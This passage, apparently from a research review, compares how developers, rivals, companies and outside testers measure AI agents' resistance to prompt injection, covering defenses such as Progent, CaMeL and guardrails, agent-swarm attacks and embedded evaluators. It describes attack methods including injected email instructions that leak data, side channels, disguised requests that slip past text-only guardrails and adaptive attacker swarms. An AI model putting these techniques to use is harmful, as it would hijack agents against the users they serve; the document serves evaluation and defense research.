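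The second option may be more promising than the tests of Progent suggest. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the sender is the attacker. Replying is allowed, so the attacker could inject an instruction to include private information in the reply. Progent checks the recipient and the other inputs to the call but doesn't track where the information came from. Narisetty and colleagues next plan to test attacks that use only permitted actions. Permission systems also don't stop an injection that only makes the agent give the user a false summary.

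CaMeL deals with part of this problem by tracking data. It writes a plan from the user's request before reading any outside text, labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels before each tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that it blocked every injection of the kind it was designed to stop.

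CaMeL's developers also looked for ways around their own defense and demonstrated two working side channels, which leak information through a system's behavior without sending the information itself. For example, if a plan opens a certain web page only when a bank balance is above $10,000, the page's owner can learn something about the balance from whether the agent visits. One of the side channels exploited an indirect dependency like this, and the other used errors that the attacker could trigger. The developers also discussed a third channel, based on timing, which their version of CaMeL mitigates. They concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks."

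This self-test is more informative than a low attack success rate because it shows users what the defense doesn't protect. The developers were also unusually well qualified to run it. Five of CaMeL's ten authors later co-wrote the retest that broke twelve defenses but did not test CaMeL. Expert attackers have therefore examined CaMeL closely, but they were also its developers. Narisetty and colleagues found no thorough, independent adaptive evaluation of any system of this type.

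### Attacks that can't learn from failure

PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model to find and delete any injected text before the agent reads the rest. With GPT-4.1, it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 54.5% to zero, even though the developers counted a case as a success if any of four static attacks worked. They then used AgentVigil, which five of them had helped create, to attack PromptArmor adaptively. AgentVigil repeatedly rewrites attack templates and builds on the ones that succeed. The five best templates it found succeeded in only 0.34% of cases.

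Shi, Zhu and colleagues also tested those templates on an agent without PromptArmor, a type of check missing from the Progent reproduction. The templates succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% for templates that AgentVigil had developed against the undefended agent. Adapting to the defense had produced attacks that were much weaker in general and hardly better at beating PromptArmor.

A likely reason is that AgentVigil had almost no successes to build on. If nearly every attempt fails, the results don't separate promising templates from useless ones. Nasr and colleagues scored failed attempts too, which gave their search attack more feedback. They cite PromptArmor's evaluation as an example of the common practice of using a general attack program without tailoring it to the defense. The 0.34% is therefore better evidence about AgentVigil than about what a determined attacker could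 do.

*RAISED* has the same problem but, unlike the PromptArmor paper, does not count the failed attack as evidence for its defense. In this defense, a model writes its own practice tasks and injections, and a copy of the model is trained to respond to the injected version of each task as the original responded to the clean one. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success from 39.5% to 1.0% for Gemma, an open model from Google, almost exactly the reduction reported for Progent. Comparing the two headline results would not reveal that *RAISED* claims protection only against static attacks.

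An attack can also fail because of how the test is scored. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study in which output filtering blocked all 15,000 attacks, tested whether an attacker could extract secrets from a model's standing instructions. The filter blocked any answer that contained text from those instructions. To detect leaks, the researchers searched the answers for exact copies of the secrets, the chatbot's name and phrases of seven or more words from the instructions.

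The filter and the leak detector therefore checked for nearly the same thing. The filter should already have blocked any leak that the researchers could have detected, so a result of zero was close to guaranteed. If the model had spelled a secret backward, the filter would have let it through and the researchers would have recorded no leak. The attacker also used leak scores to choose which attempts to build on, and against the filter every score was zero.

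The same study also shows how a developer can stop testing too soon. One of the other defenses told the model to rank its developer's instructions above the user's. The attacker needed 247 rounds of ten attempts each to get a severe leak, and its scores stayed near zero until they suddenly jumped. A developer who stopped after a few hundred attempts would have seen little sign of the problem.

The study's conclusion that only the filter withstood the attacks is also too strong. When the researchers combined all the defenses except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the scores were too low for any leak to have included a secret. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, and the paper recommends testing with tools like the company's own.

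### AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a tool that checks an agent's actions, such as deleting a file or running a command, before they take effect. The tool allows each action, warns about it, blocks it or refers it for review. Yang also built the benchmark used to test it, which has 300 scenarios, each labeled with the correct verdict. With all its rules switched on, the tool gave the correct verdict 97.0% of the time. But four of those rules matched made-up web domains that appear only in the benchmark, so Yang switched them off for the main result, which was 95.0%.

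Yang also reports 96.7% accuracy on a second set of 630 scenarios, but says he patched the rules before this run, so the result doesn't show how the tool handles unfamiliar cases. Both disclosures make the results easier to interpret, and the first lowered his reported result by two percentage points. The test still isn't independent, because he decided the correct verdicts in his own benchmark. He designed AgentTrust mainly for accidents and common tricks for disguising commands, so neither figure estimates how well it would do against someone who had studied its rules.

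### Refusals credited to a guardrail

Developers can also credit a defense for work that the underlying model did. Many systems put a guardrail, a separate classifier, in front of a model that is also trained to refuse harmful requests. If such a system refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests, the guardrail could have blocked anywhere from none to all 70 of them.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's. When a guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never sees the request. They counted those messages as the guardrail's refusals and all other refusals as the model's. They tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, with two models that also accept images, using 100 harmful requests in each test. In some tests they disguised the requests, for example as a coding exercise.

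| What the guardrail read | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the original, but it can easily occur in a test. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard code for one defense stored each request in a single field, which didn't separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark had on file. When this defense read only what an attacker would send, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3. Four other testing programs and the benchmark itself had the same flaw. A developer who reused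 such code could unknowingly give a defense the original request.

In another test, they put undisguised requests into images. One system refused all 100 requests, and its guardrail, which could read images, had blocked 99 of them. Another system refused 91, but its guardrail could read only text and had blocked none, so the model had made all 91 refusals itself. The refusal totals alone make the two guardrails look about equally good. A customer who moved the second guardrail to a more compliant model would lose nearly all of the apparent protection.

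The guardrail's share of refusals doesn't show how many harmful answers it prevented, since the model might have refused the same requests anyway. To find that out, a developer also has to test the model alone. Progent's developers did this with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Injections succeeded 0.5% of the time with Progent and 6.8% without it. Someone who saw only the first figure might credit Progent with stopping 99.5% of the attacks, when the model alone resisted 93.2%.

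## AI companies' own robustness figures and outside red teams

AI companies publish figures on how well their agents resist prompt injection, mostly in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Customers may choose a model partly by these figures, so the companies have a direct interest in good results. But they often let outsiders write the attacks or run the tests. To interpret a figure, a reader needs to know who wrote the attacks, who ran and paid for the test, and how many attempts the attacker had.

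### Attacks collected from public contests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, gives results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and AI developers. Gray Swan holds public contests in which people try to hijack agents. From the contestants' attacks it picked 1,804 that worked against many models, and it ran the test itself, in 37 scenarios. An attacker with one attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't mention who paid for it. (Anthropic released a newer version in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

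Outsiders wrote these attacks, but the attacks are static because the contestants aimed them at other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the contests, because, it explains, contestants tailor attacks to their targets, which makes those models look worse than the rest. The rule is fair for comparing models, but it also means that nobody had tailored these attacks to Fable 5.1, as a serious attacker would.

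The benchmark also changes as Gray Swan holds new contests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic originally reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 card puts that rate at 4.8%, probably because Anthropic had since made the test harder by adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Fable 5.1's rate on the same test is 1.0%, about four-fifths lower than Opus 5's, but comparing it with the original 2.0% would suggest that the rate had only halved.

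Anthropic also published Gray Swan's results for its competitors' models. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 9.2% for the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their general blocking classifiers on but without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, whereas it tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

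In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, a classifier passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the low attack success rate could be partly due to that model. The handoffs made little difference, however. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

Google's figure also comes from Gray Swan's contests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* cites Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found that contestants' attacks succeed less than 1% of the time when reused on recent Gemini models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also covers prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'"

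### One attempt or a hundred

A company can report very different figures for the same model depending on how many attempts it allows attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.953^10), and at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The real rate rises more slowly because some cases are much harder to attack than others. Once an attacker has broken the easy cases, further attempts go into the hard ones.

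A simple model reproduces the reported figures almost exactly. Suppose that in 37 of every 100 cases no attempt works, and in the other 63 each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working. A single attempt then succeeds in 4.7% of all cases (63% of 7.5%). After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 54% of the 63 vulnerable cases, or 34 of the 100. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all 63.

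| Attempts | Reported | Every attempt has a 4.7% chance | 37 of 100 cases never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Real cases won't divide this neatly, and three figures aren't enough to tell whether the remaining 37 are safe or would fall after several thousand attempts. The US government's tests of an older Claude model show the same pattern. CAISI's average attack success rate rose from 57% to only 80% after 25 tries. It would have reached practically 100% if every try had had an independent 57% chance of success, but some of the attacker's tasks were much harder than others.

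The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people has one attempt on each, and at a 4.7% success rate would hijack about 47 agents. Someone who keeps emailing one company's finance director has many attempts, so the 63% figure is a better guide. Anthropic could truthfully say that Opus 4.5 resisted 95% of strong attacks, even though a critic would be right that a persistent attacker would usually get through. Opus 4.5 also did better than its competitors, some of which had attack success rates as high as 92%.

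The sources disagree about which test produced these numbers. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, used on a coding agent, while The Decoder attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. Anthropic lists the benchmark and the adaptive tests separately in its system card. The Decoder is more likely to be right, because it also gives results for Google's and OpenAI's models, which a shared benchmark would include. If so, the attacks were static, and an adaptive attacker might do better than 63%.

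### Settings, safeguards and what the company counts

An agent's resistance to attacks also depends on its environment, so publishing results from only one environment can make an agent look safer than it is. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

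VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on a coding agent using Opus 4.8, a later model, and in 2.09% with safeguards. Both rates are higher than the earlier zero, but the two coding tests may have used different environments or attacks of different strength. Such figures can't show whether the model has improved unless the test stays the same.

Anthropic also had professional red-teamers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. VentureBeat's headline figure for the browser agent was 31% before safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The result also doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks better than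 the ones the testers used.

The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on whether attempts or environments are counted. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker it built itself, which combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic also ran the test and counted successes as a share of all attacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives a 1% success rate for an attacker of this description. That rate could mean that every attempt succeeded in one environment out of a hundred and none succeeded elsewhere. It could also mean that one attempt succeeded in each environment, in which case a persistent attacker would always succeed.

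### Government testers and paid contestants

CAISI's new attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% of the time, compared with 11% for existing attacks. CAISI had no product to defend, and the same testers, with help from the UK AI Security Institute, ran both sets of attacks, so allegiance bias can't explain the difference.

The new attacks, which the team wrote for AgentDojo's office workspace, also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in. CAISI added more dangerous goals for the attacker, such as running a malicious program on the user's computer, copying all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried these out too.

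CAISI warns that an average attack success rate does not show how serious the successful attacks are. One of its five main tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal a user's five largest files, delete the originals and email a ransom demand. Getting an agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and very damaging. A defense that blocked only the harmless email would lower the average without making the user much safer.

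Public contests bring in far more attackers than a government team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gray Swan contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

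Contestants want their attacks to succeed, which counters a developer's incentive to stop testing early. Gray Swan's incentives are more mixed because, as a security company, it benefits if people think agents need testing, but it also works with the developers whose models it tests. Some of the people involved work on both sides. Kamalika Chaudhuri, for example, co-wrote both the paper on a 2026 Gray Swan contest and Google DeepMind's study of agent swarms.

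### Agent swarms

By fall 2026, the contestants' attacks had almost stopped working on the best models. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to know whether the models were secure or the attacks were just too weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, describes how they used groups of AI agents to search for injections together.

The swarm has eight teams of two agents. Each agent can test 20 injections on the target, for a maximum of 320 per scenario. The agents see how the target responded, post notes on a shared board and look up the best attempts so far. Each team starts with a suggested strategy from a collection the researchers built during earlier attacks on an older Gemini model.

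The researchers wrote 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless. They chose harmless goals because a model may refuse an obviously harmful instruction even when it can't tell the attacker's instructions from the user's. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker injects an instruction to record a set of vital signs in a health tracker. An attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

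The table gives attack success rates, with a different model running the swarm in each column. The swarm had 150 attempts in the first four columns of results.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
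| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have had a perfect score if the researchers had used only the three weaker attackers. When Argon itself was the attacker, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios after 150 attempts and 34 after 320. The success rate showed no sign of leveling off, unlike the rate for Opus 4.5. This is probably because the attacking agents learn from their failures, while the attacks in a benchmark stay the same.

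Learning from one scenario to the next helped even more. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest swarm succeeded 66% of the time with its prepared strategies, and 95% of the time when it started with none but could save successful methods for later scenarios. A test that treats each case separately doesn't measure this advantage, which a real attacker would have.

The researchers found that Argon was better than the other attackers at making the injected action look like a step in the user's task, and at rewording an injection to avoid making the target suspicious. Among five attacking models, the one with by far the best score on a separate hacking benchmark was also the best at prompt injection. If that pattern holds, a company's robustness figure will become outdated as attackers get access to better models, even if its agent doesn't change.

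The 34% rate isn't directly comparable to the rate of less than 1% for recent Gemini models on contestants' attacks. The swarm tailored its attacks to the target and had many more attempts. Its goals were also mostly harmless, and the researchers had turned off the defenses that Google places around its models. They left those defenses on in their small AgentDojo comparison, and a swarm running on GLM-5.3 broke fewer than a tenth of the scenarios even on the much weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash. With all its defenses on, Argon would probably do better against an attacker seeking real harm than the 34% rate suggests.

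Google DeepMind built and ran the attacks, and it had a stake in the models under attack. One of the researchers, Chongyang Shi, had led a 2025 paper on defending Gemini, but three others had worked on the retest of twelve defenses. The team published a much worse result for Argon than its contest score, so a company's own researchers can report strong attacks on its product. The comparison with other companies still favors Google, since its newest model did far better than the three open-weight models. The study did not test Claude or GPT models as defenders.

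### Evaluators with inside access

Outsiders who test a released product can't see which tests the company ran and left out of its system card. An evaluator working inside the company might be able to, as the FDA can for drug trials.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy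 chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) quotes the terms under which METR can publish its reports. Anthropic can't veto the reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

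METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of its first reports after the announcement, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports those conclusions.

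The terms did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) then disputed Anthropic's similar decision about its next model, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times. Neither METR report deals with prompt injection, so the arrangement has not yet produced an outside check on the robustness figures.

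OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each assess within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope could matter more than the right to redact. If it covers only finished tests, an assessor can confirm that the reported figure is accurate without learning that the company stopped before trying a stronger attack.

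METR now evaluates both companies, so it has a basis for comparing them. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its cooperation. If the company can end the evaluator's access, the evaluator has a reason to avoid conflict. METR has still disagreed publicly with Anthropic, which suggests that this hasn't stopped it from speaking out.

Auditors may have a more direct financial stake. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the same kind of influence over the audits as drug makers have over the trials they pay for. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments the companies made in September. Minimum standards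 for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

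## How large the inflation is, and how much of it is allegiance

In most of these cases, developers' results are better than other people's, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to the difference between a 2% and a 96% attack success rate. Some of that variation comes from how researchers measured the gap. Converting the results to odds ratios makes them easier to compare, although they still don't all measure the same thing.

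### The gaps on one scale

In the table, a ratio of 1 means no gap. A ratio above 1 means the product looked better in the developer's or sponsor's results, or in the weaker of two tests.

| Case | Gap | As an odds ratio | Same product? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | Larger benefit in believers' trials | 1.31 | Same type of therapy | Training, checks on delivery |
| Antidepressants, journals against FDA files | 0.10 standard deviations | 1.2 | Yes, in the same trials | Which results appeared, and how authors analyzed them |
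| Psychiatric drugs, maker's trials against others | Lead 49% larger | No conversion | Yes | Publication, timing |
| Violence risk tools | 6.22 against 3.08 | 2.0 | No, a different mix of tools | Offenders, type of offense |
| School programs, own test against independent test | 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations | 1.5 to 1.8 | Yes, in the same study | Content of the test |
| Image classifiers | Median fall of 3.9 points | 1.2 | Yes | Strength of the attack |
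| Progent | Benefit of 66 against 8 | 8 | Yes, on different models | Model, choice of tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested by CAISI | 11% against 81% | 34 | Yes | Strength of the attack, but not the tester |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% against 96% | 1,200 | Yes | Strength of the attack |

For example, multiplying the 0.10 for antidepressants by 1.81, as before, gives 0.18, the logarithm of an odds ratio of 1.2. The image classifiers' median fall of 3.9 percentage points also corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2 for a classifier that was right half the time. That fall was measured in a retest that didn't single out weak-looking defenses, and it is no larger than the gaps in medicine.

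For MetaSecAlign, the odds of a successful attack were 2 to 98 (0.0204) in the developers' test and 96 to 4 (24) in the retest, about 1,200 times as high. This ratio compares only attacks on the defended model, so it doesn't measure how far the developers' test overstated the defense's benefit. That also depends on how often each attack works without the defense.

In the 2026 comparison of seven defenses on two small models, static attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 46.2% of the time without a defense and 4.5% with MetaSecAlign, an odds ratio of 18. Adaptive attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time without a defense and 25.0% with MetaSecAlign, an odds ratio of 4. The static test therefore overstated the benefit by a factor of about 4.5. This factor is rough because the adaptive attacks used only 40 cases, but it is the right kind of number to compare with the 1.31 for psychotherapy.

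Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, did report a baseline. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in their test, an odds ratio of 66, and from 25.8% to 4.2% in the later reproduction, an odds ratio of 8. The reported odds ratio is about eight times the reproduced one, but the reproduction used a much smaller model than they did. The reproduced odds ratio was also higher, about 12, in both banking and Slack. Averaging the attack success rates over all three settings lowers it to 8, including the workspace, where no attack worked even without Progent.

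### Average effects and strongest attackers

Medical researchers usually want to know a treatment's average effect, because a health service will give it to many patients. An average is less useful to someone protecting an AI agent, since attackers will keep using whatever works best. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense isn't robust if even one adaptive attack beats it. The 1.31 for psychotherapy is an average across 30 meta-analyses, including 12 in which believers got worse results than other researchers, while the 96% for MetaSecAlign comes from a search for the highest number.

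Such a search will produce a gap even if every tester is equally motivated. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a competition in which teams submitted programs that attack AI systems. All 22 attack programs, including one from the organizers, ran on the same small open model. The attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 scored battles, about 20%. The best and worst programs' success rates differed by 23.3 percentage points, although every team wanted its attacks to work.

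If the programs' success rates follow a bell curve, a range of 23.3 points among 22 programs implies a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best program should succeed about 31% of the time. An honest developer with average attacking skill would then report 20%, and the best outsider would report 31%. This gap would widen as more outsiders tried, even if no one became more biased.

The odds ratio also becomes infinite when a developer reports zero successful attacks and a retest finds even one. In *The Same Zero* (2026), one of the researchers' setups allowed no successful attacks on their own test but failed in about 11 of 576 runs (1.9%) on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The researchers attribute the original zero to the model's own refusals, which depend on context. By odds ratio, this small change is larger than MetaSecAlign's rise from 2% to 96%.

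### How results change when the stake doesn't

To measure how much of a gap comes from the tester's stake, we need to know how much results vary for other reasons. Jain, Hartmann and Li's main experiment helps because one team ran all of it. It has 21 scenarios, including one where an attacker tries to get a review assistant to accept a bad paper. The attacker is a language model that has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, in 945 battles overall.

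Jain and colleagues then scored the same saved battles with different cutoffs. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of the time against Gemini. Over all 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. The models, attacks and scoring rule were identical, so a developer who stopped after one round could truthfully have reported that no attack succeeded against two of the three models.

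The software used to run attacks can make just as large a difference. In *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum is a critical security blind spot*, bdtechtalks reports that the security company Lasso Security ran the same attacking models on two frameworks. With one framework, the model Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 22 of 100 attacks and averaged 14.3 turns per attack. With the other, a translation problem ended its attacks after an average of one turn, and it succeeded only once. A tester who used only the second framework might have concluded that the targets were secure.

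| What changed | Attack success | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted, from 1 to 15 | 0.3% to 11.4% | 41 |
| Framework running Kimi K2.6's attacks | 1% to 22% | 28 |
| Attacker given information about how MELON works | 76% to 95% | 6 |
| Attacking model, from GPT-5.4 to Opus 4.6 | 5.4% to 16.8% | 3.5 |
| Defender's memory of earlier rounds removed | 31.5% to 57.4% | 2.9 |
| Scoring rule, from narrow to broad | 11.4% to 16.1% | 1.5 |

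In each row, the same people ran both versions of the test. All of these odds ratios exceed the 1.31 for psychotherapy, and most exceed the 2.0 for violence risk tools. If a retest changes one of these conditions along with the tester, its result can't show how much the tester's stake mattered.

More rounds help the attacker mainly because it learns from earlier ones. In a separate experiment with 15 attempts per battle, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they couldn't. Attacks also work much less often when testers reuse them on another model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again 67% of the time on the original target but only 12% on the other two models. This helps explain why fixed collections of old attacks make new systems look safe.

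The scoring rule changed which model looked safest. The narrow rule mostly checked specific parts of the defender's answer for a leaked secret or forbidden action, while the broad rule searched the whole answer, including refusals. Opus lost 25 of 315 battles under the narrow rule and 48 under the broad one, while GPT-5.4's losses rose only from 30 to 34. The broad rule isn't necessarily more accurate, because it also counts answers that repeat the attacker's own text as losses.

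The choice of scenarios matters as much as the scoring. Jain and colleagues tested a defense consisting of a paragraph that tells the model to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Over six scenarios, it cut attack success from 41% to 26%. In the two scenarios where attackers falsely claimed authority, it cut successful attacks from 23 of 90 to none, but it made no difference where they tried to extract a password. A developer who designed the paragraph to counter false claims of authority, and tested it only against those, would have reported that it stopped every attack.

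A test can also make a defense look better than it is by letting it read text it wouldn't see in real use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the study of guardrails, that choice alone determined whether a guardrail had a statistically significant benefit in three of four tests or in none. Stronger attacks wouldn't have revealed this error, so adaptive testing alone doesn't make a developer's figure reliable.

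In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the attack while keeping the tester the same. They ran AgentDojo's static attacks and their own adaptive ones against ten defenses. The detector PIGuard stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Their attacker learned only whether an injection had worked and didn't know which defense it faced. In the retest of twelve defenses, where the attacker could see PIGuard's confidence scores, 71% of attacks succeeded. That test also used another model and more queries, so access to the scores explains only part of the difference.

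### How results change when the tester does

Few comparisons change the tester while keeping the attack the same. For MetaSecAlign under static attacks, the developers reported an attack success rate of 2% and the retesters found 5%. The odds ratio is 2.6, higher than in psychotherapy or risk assessment, but the retesters' figure is based on only 4 successful attacks in 80 cases. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 12%, which includes the developers' 2%, so the results are compatible with no difference. For the top three image classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021, where developers and retesters used the same strong attack, the gap was less than 0.1 percentage points.

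Progent is a better case because at least five teams have tested it. Three of them were proposing rival defenses, in *SecureClaw* (2026), *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026).

| Tester | Test | Attack success with Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's developers | AgentDojo | 1.0% | About as many as without it |
| A company building similar tools | Part of AgentDojo, small model | 4.2% | 27.1% under attack, against 45.2% without it |
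| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 3.8% | 53.6% under attack, against 56.6% for SecureClaw |
| *Bounded Agents* | AgentDojo, hand-written rules | 0% | 59.7% in banking and 88.5% in workspace, against 58.8% and 86.7% for its own system |
| *EvoSafeHarness* | A different benchmark | 6.3% for injections | 56.4%, against 79.8% for EvoSafeHarness |

The four attack success rates reported for Progent on AgentDojo range from 0% to 4.2%, even though the testers had very different interests and used different models. The developers reported 1.0%, and the only lower figure, 0%, came from a rival team. None of these results involves a strong adaptive attack. However, Ma and colleagues also tried their adaptive attacks on five defenses that had nearly stopped the static ones, and only Progent held up.

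The testers disagree more about how much the defenses interfere with ordinary work than about how well they stop attacks. This is also true of CaMeL, which plans before reading outside text. Both *SecureClaw* and *EvoSafeHarness* confirm that no attack on AgentDojo got past it. But *SecureClaw* reports that it completed only 31.0% of tasks under attack, and *EvoSafeHarness* reports 41.0% of tasks, compared with 77% under attack in an earlier account. Different models and adapted code may explain much of this. A rival's stake in the result would also likely show up here, because getting a competitor's system to work well takes effort and the rival gains nothing from it. Psychotherapy trials have the same problem when therapists in the comparison group get less training.

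*Bounded Agents* shows that a rival can take precautions against this. Its researchers decided in advance to treat the two systems as equally useful if their scores differed by no more than 2 percentage points, and reported that Progent scored 1.6 points higher. A difference within the margin doesn't prove that the systems are equal, because the true difference could be larger than the estimate. The researchers released the data behind their own system's results but not behind Progent's.

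So there is little evidence that a stake changes the result of a given test of an AI defense. It may still affect which tests developers run, when they stop and what they publish. For MetaSecAlign, 3 points of the 94-point gap appeared when the tester changed and the other 91 when the attack changed. Much of the 91 could be due to the developers' stake if they chose a static test because they expected to pass it, but almost none of it is if they chose it because everyone used AgentDojo that way in 2025. The second explanation is more likely to account for most of the gap, since people with no stake who tested image classifiers also ran weak attacks, but we can't tell from the published results.

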